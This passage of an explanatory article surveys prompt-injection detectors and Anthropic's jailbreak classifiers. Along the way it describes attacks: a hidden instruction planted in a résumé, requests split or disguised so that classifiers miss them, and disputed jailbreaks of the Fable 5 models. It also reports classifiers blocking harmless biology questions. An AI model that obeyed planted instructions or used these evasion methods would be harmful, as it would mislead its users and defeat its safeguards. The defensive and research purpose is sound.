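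On the seventh task, DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks. The user and the attacker both wanted the model to judge whether a text was positive or negative, so the attacker could change the answer by altering the data, without planting an instruction. Similarly, an applicant who lies about having three years of PyTorch experience gives the detection model no instruction to follow. DataSentinel can also flag an innocent email that contains a legitimate request, because the detection model may follow the request and fail to return the key.

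### Running the agent again without the user's request

An agent's choice of tools is another kind of behavioural evidence. The agent's next action should depend on what the user asked for. If the agent would take the same action without the request, something in the data is probably directing it. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects this by running the agent a second time with the user's request masked.

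Suppose the hiring manager asks an agent that can send email to summarise a résumé, and the résumé contains a hidden order to send the applicant an interview invitation. In the ordinary run, the agent prepares the invitation. In the masked run, MELON gives the agent the same résumé but replaces the manager's request with a neutral one that normally requires no tools. If the agent prepares the same invitation, MELON raises an alarm. With an honest résumé, the masked run should not call any tools, so MELON should find no match.

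The simplest version of this idea made mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues changed it in three ways:

- If they just deleted the user's request, the model tended to imitate the earlier tool calls and make arbitrary new ones. They replaced the request with the neutral one and combined all the tool outputs into a single passage.
- The masked run often reaches the attacker's task earlier, because it has no user task to finish first. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the masked run and compares later calls in the ordinary run with all of them.
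- Two runs may describe the same action in different words. MELON ignores the accompanying text and compares only the tool calls.

To compare a call c in the ordinary run with a stored call m, MELON converts each into a list of numbers, φ(c) and φ(m), and calculates how closely they point in the same direction:

sim(c, m) = φ(c) · φ(m) / ( |φ(c)| |φ(m)| )

The detector flags the step if any similarity exceeds a threshold. Zhu and colleagues considered flagging it whenever the masked run called any tool, but this would stop the agent even when it had ignored the injection and was still doing the user's task.

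On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON combined with a protective prompt reduced attack success to 0.32% and kept utility at 68.72%. The second run roughly doubles the computation for each step. The method's design also leaves gaps. The résumé application only answers yes or no, so there are no tool calls to compare. An injection that changes a value in something the user asked for, such as Bob's email address, may also produce no matching call in the masked run, where that request is missing. If the user tells the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, the masked run may carry them out too, causing a false alarm.

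### Reading the model's internals

A detector can also rely on a model's attention weights, which PISanitizer uses to find and delete injections. Hung and colleagues looked at the weights at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. With clean data, certain attention heads concentrate on the instruction. When the data contains an injection, these heads shift towards the injection. The shift was larger for more successful attacks. In the résumé example, the heads should attend less to the manager's question when the white sentence is present.

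Their detector, Attention Tracker, first identifies the useful heads. It runs the model on 30 random sentences, and then on the same sentences with a crude injection added. For each head, let A be the total attention on the instruction, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the 30 sentences. The detector keeps a head if

(μ_clean − 4σ_clean) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

so that the two sets of values lie far apart. In Llama3-8B, only about 0.3% of the heads pass this test. The focus score of a new text is the average of A over the selected heads, and the detector flags the text if the score falls below a threshold. The model calculates these weights anyway, so the check costs almost nothing extra. On two sets of short texts, the AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for five models.

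Hung and colleagues concluded that these heads work on any dataset and that the length of the data makes little difference. But when Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, it performed close to chance for most models, because long, structured tool outputs changed the attention pattern it relies on. They used only 51 samples, so the exact figures are uncertain. They improved the detector by weighting every head by how well it separates clean from contaminated examples. The improved version still had trouble on AgentDojo, and it needs training data from the kind of application it will protect.

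BASIS uses similar information to answer two questions, whether a text contains an injection and whether the model would follow it. For each head, Qin and colleagues calculate

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

where S_ins is the attention on the instruction, S_data is the attention on the data, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Two probes then each take a weighted sum of these ratios and convert it into a probability. The researchers trained an existence probe on clean and contaminated texts to recognise an injection. They trained a breach probe only on contaminated texts, and obtained its labels by running the model and recording whether it obeyed. BASIS rejects an input only if both probabilities exceed their thresholds.

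The probes rely on different signals. In Qwen3-8B, the existence probe typically used about 10 attention heads and the breach probe between 100 and 300. The existence probe separated clean from contaminated texts perfectly, but it predicted whether an attack would work much less accurately than the breach probe, with an AUC of 0.71 against 0.95. In one test, 322 of 500 attacks failed against Qwen3-8B with no special protection in the prompt, and all 500 failed with the strongest protective wording. Most ordinary detectors still rejected nearly all of these inputs. BASIS rejected between 0% and 12% of the attacks that would have failed, depending on the prompt, and the successful attacks it let through made up at most 3.8% of the total.

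BASIS did less well on translation, where on average it needlessly rejected about 31% of the attacks that would have failed. An attacker with access to the probe scores also got 24% of a small set of optimised attacks past BASIS by targeting the breach probe. Qin and colleagues tested BASIS on four text tasks, not on agents. It relies on much the same balance of attention that caused Attention Tracker to make errors on long tool outputs, so its near-perfect detection may not carry over to such outputs.

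Developers can also compare different wordings of an instruction before deployment by averaging the breach probe's predictions over a set of test attacks. Ranking 144 combinations of model, task and wording by these averages gave nearly the same order as ranking them by measured attack success rate. A company that rents a closed model can use Attention Tracker or BASIS only if the developer supplies the scores.

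### Long inputs and AgentWatcher

The difficulty with long text is not limited to detectors that read attention weights. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, tested several detectors on six collections of long documents. On the task of summarising government reports with Qwen-3-4B, they measured the following:

| Defence | Summary score without attack | Success of simple attack | Success of combined attack |
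|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 86% | 89% |
| PromptArmor | 0.31 | 85% | 89% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.31 | 86% | 83% |
| PIGuard | 0.31 | 80% | 75% |
| DataSentinel | 0.07 | 12% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.31 | 23% | 0% |
| AgentWatcher | 0.31 | 6% | 0% |

PromptArmor and the two small classifiers missed nearly all the injections. DataSentinel stopped most of them, but the summary score without an attack fell by about three quarters, so it must also have flagged many clean reports. A detection model may lose track of a seven-character key in a long document even when nobody has planted an instruction. gpt-oss-safeguard, which also performed well, is a general guard model from OpenAI that follows written criteria.

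AgentWatcher first narrows down the text it has to check. When the agent proposes an action, AgentWatcher uses a language model to calculate the attention from the action's tokens to each token in the outside data. It finds the run of 10 tokens with the highest average attention and keeps it, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. It does the same for two more places in the text, so it keeps at most 630 tokens however long the document is. If the screening application answers "yes" to a long résumé, the white sentence should be among the passages AgentWatcher keeps.

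A second model then reads these passages together with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of written rules. One rule counts text as an injection if it is meant to divert the agent from the user's task, and another exempts instructions the agent needs to complete that task. The model gives a short explanation and a verdict, and quotes any injected text it finds. Wang and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples, half of them contaminated, but it performed well even without this training.

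On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced attack success to 1% or less, while utility fell from 73% to 71%. On the more open-ended tasks of AgentDyn, no attack succeeded. The agent completed 48.3% of its ordinary tasks there, compared with 53.3% for the undefended agent that Li and colleagues measured.

The search for influential passages seems to contribute less than the written rules and the model that applies them. When Wang and colleagues gave the same model the entire text instead of only the selected passages, it did almost as well. On government reports, the attack success rates were identical. The largest difference was on a code-writing task, where 10% of the simple attacks succeeded with the full text and 3% with the selected passages.

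One of the rules treats content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named, so that the agent can follow instructions in an email the user asked it to read. In the example of Bob's document, the manager named the meeting notes as the source of his address, so under this rule the detector might treat the attacker's line as harmless. A check takes about 8.2 seconds, so Wang and colleagues suggest running it only before risky actions, such as executing commands or using passwords.

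### Where to check and what to do with an alarm

A detector can check the input, the model's answer or an agent's proposed action. The input check comes earliest, and a company can run it without access to the main model. It covers all the text, but from the text alone it's hard to tell whether an instruction is a legitimate part of the user's task, or whether the model would obey a planted one. In an agent, the check also has to run on every tool output. BASIS and Attention Tracker work slightly later, after the model has read the input and before it writes anything.

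A check on the answer can catch an attack whose wording got past the input check. A simple version tests whether the answer suits the task, so it would flag a poem returned by the screening application. But "yes" is a valid answer to the manager's question, so the doctored résumé passes. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this method fails whenever the attacker's task and the user's task are of the same type. Checking answers is more useful against jailbreaks, where the answer itself is harmful.

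An action check, as in MELON and AgentWatcher, examines the agent's actions, where an injection can do damage, and it can take the user's request into account. It misses attacks that only corrupt what the agent tells the user, unless it treats the final answer as an action, as AgentWatcher can. It may also detect an attack late, since an agent that proposes a suspicious payment has already carried out the earlier steps of the task.

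After an alarm, the application can block the text or action, clean it, ask a person, or record the event and continue. Blocking leaves the manager without an answer. Cleaning works only if the application can find the planted words, which the tool PromptLocate does using existing detectors. Asking a person works better when the detector gives a reason. AgentWatcher, for example, can stop the agent and warn the user, and it quotes the injected text, which would let the manager recognise the trick at once. A bare probability from a classifier would be much harder to judge. Recording alone doesn't stop an attack in the résumé the manager is reading, but a company can use the records to measure how often a new detector is wrong before letting it block anything.

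## How do classifiers guard deployed models against jailbreaks?

Checking a model's answers is more useful against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on it in its main defence against jailbreaks. Two research papers and a series of model releases show how that defence developed.

In the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. Their main concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A person without scientific training who wants to build such a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many questions and can't tell when an answer is wrong. A jailbreak that works on only some of those questions is much less useful to that person, so the defence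 can succeed even if it lets some harmful answers through.

### Training from written rules

The developer starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and forbid. For chemical weapons, the allowed categories include listing common medicines and explaining high-school chemistry, while the forbidden ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed list essential because without it the classifiers refuse too much.

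Language models then turn the rules into training data:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes questions in every category and answers to them. Another model removes examples in which the first one refused anyway.
2. The researchers vary the examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known types of jailbreak. The label, harmful or harmless, stays the same.
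3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new ones.
4. The researchers add harmless material from outside contractors, so that the classifiers also learn what ordinary use looks like.

If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting to collect real attacks.

The defence uses two classifiers, both language models fine-tuned on the data. The input classifier evaluates the whole prompt. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, because users see the answer as the model generates it. If a score crosses a threshold, the application cuts the answer off.

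Training the output classifier is awkward because each label covers a whole answer, while the classifier has to judge unfinished ones. Let y be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, z_t the classifier's raw score after t tokens, and p_t the probability derived from it. Training minimises

L = λ · L_next + Σ ℓ(y, p_t), summed over every token t

where ℓ(y, p) is the same loss that developers use to train other guard classifiers. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which acts as a stabiliser, and λ sets its weight.

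The simplest choice for p_t is σ(z_t), with σ as in SecAlign's loss. In use, however, a single high score ends the answer for good, so the highest score so far is what counts. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because only one token in each answer then receives any feedback. The researchers blended the two:

p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω · max σ(z_s), over all tokens s up to t

They raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

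### Paying people to break it

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and explained the architecture to them. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400), but acknowledge that this may be too high because they calibrated it on hours that participants reported.

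A language model graded each answer against a list of the key facts that a helpful-only model usually gives. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the helpful-only model's. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level. When answers had to match the helpful-only model's level of detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports combined.

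An attacker who gets detailed answers six times out of ten gains a lot of harmful information, but it may be of limited use in a long process. If the process had ten steps and the attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation and stress that it is only illustrative, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

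The test had weaknesses that could overstate or understate the risk from jailbreaks. Many high-scoring answers were unfocused and gained points through length, so the marking probably overstated how much they would help an attacker. But participants could claim payment once their answers were half as detailed as the helpful-only model's, so they had less reason to look for a stronger attack. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

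The researchers also reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system. The attack success rate was about 16% on the helpful-only model and 14% on the model with ordinary safety training. Both rates are low because many participants had watered down their questions to get past the safeguards. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%, so the classifiers stopped far more of these attacks than refusal training did.

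But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version for chemical weapons, with a much longer list of allowed content, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The refusal rate rose more for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute.

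The second version had a low refusal rate, but it faced only automated tests, not human red-teamers. The result from thousands of hours of human red-teaming applies to the first version, which refused nearly half of all traffic.

### Judging the answer together with its prompt

Further testing showed a gap in the two-classifier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can split or disguise a request and its answer so that neither looks harmful alone. Because one classifier checks only the prompt and the other checks only the answer, both may miss the attack.

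Such disguises make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one of these attacks and 32.3% under another. The difference concerned the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

The remedy is an exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone, as the input classifier did. As the model writes its answer, the exchange classifier checks it a few tokens at a time, together with the prompt. The existing input classifier did this job well without special training. The exchange classifier uses about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers because a larger model now reads the answers.

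Cunningham and colleagues ran a new red-teaming programme with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as well as an unguarded model. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the earlier design, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours on average to find. One of the 2 also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. The two systems protected different versions of Claude, but the researchers argue that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers.

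### A cheap check before an expensive one

To bring the cost down, the researchers arranged two exchange classifiers as a cascade. A small one checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which makes the decision. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and r is the share of traffic that the first one passes on, the average cost of an exchange is

c₁ + r · c₂

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. On average, the system therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of that. With a newer underlying model and more efficient software, the system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

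A cascade can tolerate many false positives from its first stage. If the small classifier flags a harmless chemistry question, the user doesn't notice, because the large classifier clears it. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of their known attacks. A missed attack is more serious, because it never reaches the second stage.

In 569,000 queries, participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. They took 33 hours on average to find one, and no single jailbreak got answers to all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A paid programme's failure to find one is therefore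 evidence of what its participants could do in the time they had, and more skilled attackers may succeed.

OpenAI also uses a two-tier design, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its system card for GPT-5 describes a fast classifier that decides only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a second check runs that needs more computing power. Anthropic's small classifier looks for signs of a jailbreak instead. Filtering by subject would send a biology student's homework to the second tier along with an attacker's question. This uses more computing power, but an attacker would gain less by making a biology question sound innocent.

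### Replacing the first classifier with a probe

Even a small classifier has to read every token that the protected model has already read. A linear probe avoids this repetition by using the activations that the protected model has already computed. Let ψ_t be the list of the model's activations at token t, from all its layers. The probe calculates

p_t = σ( W · ψ_t + b )

where W contains one learned weight for each activation and b is a learned constant. In words, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

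Running a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe trained in the ordinary way made too many mistakes, and the researchers changed the training in two ways. The first change smooths the scores, so that one odd token cannot condemn an answer:

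z̄_t = (1/M) Σ ( W · ψ_{t−k} + b ), summed over k from 0 to M − 1

The smoothed score z̄_t is the average raw score of the last M tokens, and M = 16 worked best. In deployment, the system instead keeps a running average that gradually gives older tokens less weight, so it stores one number per conversation rather than the last 16 scores.

The second change deals with labels that cover a whole exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph on laboratory safety, and only one goes on to something dangerous. The shared paragraph then appears in the data once with the label "harmful" and once with the label "harmless". An ordinary loss would teach the probe to give it a probability of 0.5, although nothing in it is dangerous. The researchers therefore weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe already thinks the text is:

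L = Σ w_t · ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), summed over t, with w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), summed over every token s

The weights w_t add up to 1. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores.

In an invented example, an exchange has only three scores, −4, −3 and 3, which get weights of about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.06, because almost all the weight falls on the third score, which is right. An unweighted average would give 2.37 and would push the probe to raise its first two scores, even if the text at that point was innocent. If the exchange is harmless, the third score is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is 3.04, compared with 1.04 for the unweighted average. The probe can therefore keep its scores low until something harmful appears, but a confident mistake is penalised heavily.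 This matches the system in practice, where one alarm ends the answer.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by people whose attempts had been kept out of the training data. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, a probe reading all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed 1.4% of attacks. It missed fewer than the small classifier from the cascade and slightly more than the large one. However, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, none of which targeted a probe.

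Mistakes overlapped less between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. This may be because the probe uses information about how the protected model processes the exchange, which a separate model reading the text doesn't have. Averaging the scores of the probe and the large classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

The final system therefore uses the probe as the first stage. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the large classifier reads the exchange, and the decision depends on

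z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without letting it block anything, a method called shadow deployment. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the large classifier. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the system needed only about 5.5% of the compute required to run the large classifier on all traffic, compared with 43% for the earlier cascade.

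### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues give the following figures, with the cost of the 2025-style pair of classifiers set at 100%:

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
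| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is the firmest result. If the pair of classifiers adds about a quarter to the compute needed to run the model, as in 2025, the final system adds less than 1%. Refusals fell less steadily, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. Refusals for all four systems are well below the 0.38 points of 2025, but that figure comes from different classifiers and a different sample.

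The vulnerability rates are based on small counts. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. At the first system's rate, they would have found between three and four. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at random, red-teamers would find one or none about 12% of the time in a system as vulnerable as the first. The final system is probably harder to break, but the counts are too small to tell by how much, and a low rate is not proof of safety, since experts did break the cascade.

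### From refusal to fallback in Claude Fable

Anthropic applied this design to a wider range of subjects with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of vetted organisations the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release without new protection. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

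When Fable's classifiers flag a request, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it, and the user receives a notice. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if the request were refused, so the thresholds can be stricter. It also means that the defence is only as safe as the weaker model. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That is up to a hundred times the 0.05% in the 2026 paper, although a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers have a much broader scope.

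Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic at first planned to lower the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing rival models, without telling users. After strong criticism from researchers, the company switched within about a day to the visible fallback.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a cascade of cybersecurity safeguards. A probe reads the model's activations and escalates anything related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier, which takes the probe's result into account when deciding. The probe selects by subject, so it is closer to OpenAI's first tier than to the jailbreak detector in the 2026 paper. The developers weighted the training data towards long tasks by agents, because they expect the most serious abuse there.

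In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers fired consistently, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The classifiers work separately from the model's own refusals, which were slightly weaker than Fable 5's. Without classifiers or a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 94.67% of single harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5.

### Two disputed jailbreaks

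In the days after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it and published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of the safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said the hacker had persuaded the model to keep talking after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers. It also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, and that the others contained only general, publicly available information.

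The two sides defined "jailbreak" differently. A user who gets an answer the model is supposed to refuse has jailbroken it in the ordinary sense. Anthropic counted only attacks that defeat the classifiers and give real help towards something dangerous. Its definition fits the purpose of the classifiers better, but Anthropic itself judged whether these examples met it.

The second dispute had larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed no ability unique to Fable 5. All the other models Anthropic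 tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The company admits that this classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic describes such mistakes as a consequence of a deliberate "safety margin". The classifiers block requests that are probably harmless but somewhat resemble harmful ones, so that a small jailbreak unlocks only harmless requests. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique unlocked only requests within this margin. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

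This reasoning requires a way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one, but the industry had no agreed scale. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak on how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the proposed scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

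Outside testers have looked for serious jailbreaks in Anthropic's Fable models. Before the launch of Fable 5, participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. For Fable 5.1, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities, but never obtained a working exploit from the model alone. In ten cases its testers got useful pieces through separate requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and in four of those a weaker model helped to complete an exploit. Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or ambiguous questions and got useful information on two.

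### Fewer false alarms, and a second look afterwards

Fable 5 launched with very broad classifiers. The day after its release, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and triggered a fallback, though the same question no longer did so by the time the article appeared. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology at first because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

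In August the company rewrote the constitution for biology, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists need special access. Because the rules were written down, the developer could move the boundary by changing the text and generating new examples.

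Fable 5.1 also allowed some requests that Fable 5 had blocked. It lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to study. The system card still says that the classifiers will block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.2, in November, blocks fell by about another 55% in early testing, with drops of 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Flagged requests about cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology to Opus 5. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The percentages are all relative, so readers can't tell from them how often innocent users are still sent to a fallback model.

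A classifier that blocks answers has to decide within moments and very rarely raise false alarms. Anthropic also checks conversations without blocking them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, after each response, adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Its answer covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it, with a one-sentence explanation. The check takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

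On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. That is 20 times the share of traffic that the production classifiers refused in the 2026 paper, which would be too high for blocking but may be acceptable for choosing what to review. The figures omit harmful conversations that both the method and the stronger classifier missed. A jailbreak that misleads Claude during the conversation may also mislead it during the assessment. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

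## What do false alarms cost?

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when a service handles millions of harmless exchanges. Suppose a chat service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system refused, the classifier flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the flagged exchanges are harmful.

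### Why most alarms are false

Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let q be the share of exchanges that are harmful. The chance that a flagged exchange is harmful is then

P(harmful | flag) = q(1 − FNR) / [ q(1 − FNR) + (1 − q) · FPR ]

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is both harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share that is flagged at all. Because q is 0.00001, the harmless term in the denominator is about 50 times larger than the harmful one. The table gives the results at other false positive rates, with 95% of harmful exchanges caught in each case. Its top row uses the rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for their 2025 classifiers.

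| False positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 95 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. If the classifier with a 0.05% false-alarm rate caught all 100 harmful exchanges, that share would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. But only about one unflagged exchange in two million is harmful, so the absence of an alarm is reassuring.

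The argument comes from older work on network security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied it to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagines a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector flags all 20 of those records, two-thirds of its alarms will be right only if it falsely flags no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records. If it falsely flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms will be right.

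Axelsson expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to check. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to them. Waiting for a second alarm would greatly reduce false alarms if errors were independent, since at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, two in a row would happen once in four million pairs of harmless exchanges. But a virologist's questions tend to resemble one another, so a classifier that wrongly flags one will often flag the next. Waiting also lets the first harmful answer through.

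The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how rare attacks are. In the earlier example of 1,000 résumés, 100 were doctored, and a detector that flagged 75 of those and 18 honest ones was right in 81% of its alarms. If only one résumé in 1,000 were doctored, the same detector would be right less than 4% of the time. Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic, so alarms look more trustworthy in tests than they would in use. Munirathinam tested a combination of detectors on 50 business documents, 30 of them with injections. The combination caught 22, and its F1 score of 0.815 implies two false alarms among the 20 clean documents, so 92% of its alarms were right. If one document in 1,000 contained an injection, a detector with the same error rates would be right less than 1% of the time.

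Nobody knows the true rate of attacks on chat services. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning biology research efforts over 30 days of activity. Each could involve many exchanges, and the count excludes any efforts Anthropic missed. Anthropic also couldn't be certain that any of these users intended harm, so it may be unclear whether an alarm was right even after an investigation.

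### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the application acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Axelsson plots the possible settings as a curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, which runs from flagging nothing to flagging everything. A better detector catches more attacks at the same false alarm rate, but the developer still has to choose a threshold.

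The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that an exchange with a given score is harmful, M the harm done by missing an attack, and B the harm done by blocking an innocent user. Blocking does less expected harm than letting the exchange through if

p · M > (1 − p) · B, which means p > B / (B + M)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, the developer should block any exchange with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the cut-off is about 0.1%. A detector can therefore be worth having even if 98% of its alarms are false. However, even the least suspicious exchanges it flags, which are less likely to be harmful than the average alarm, have to exceed the cut-off. For the hiring manager, interviewing an unqualified applicant is about as bad as turning away an honest one, so it makes sense to reject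 a résumé only if it is more likely than not to be doctored.

Anthropic's "safety margin" follows the same logic. The company blocked almost all biology questions at Fable 5's launch because, it says, misuse in that field could be catastrophic. The harm of a miss also depends on what the model can do that other tools can't. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5, which is cheaper and much less capable at hacking, comes with classifiers that block writing exploits but by default allow searching for vulnerabilities. For Fable 5, the company also blocked a large fraction of requests it considers low-risk, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. It also gave the more capable Fable 5.1 a wider margin.

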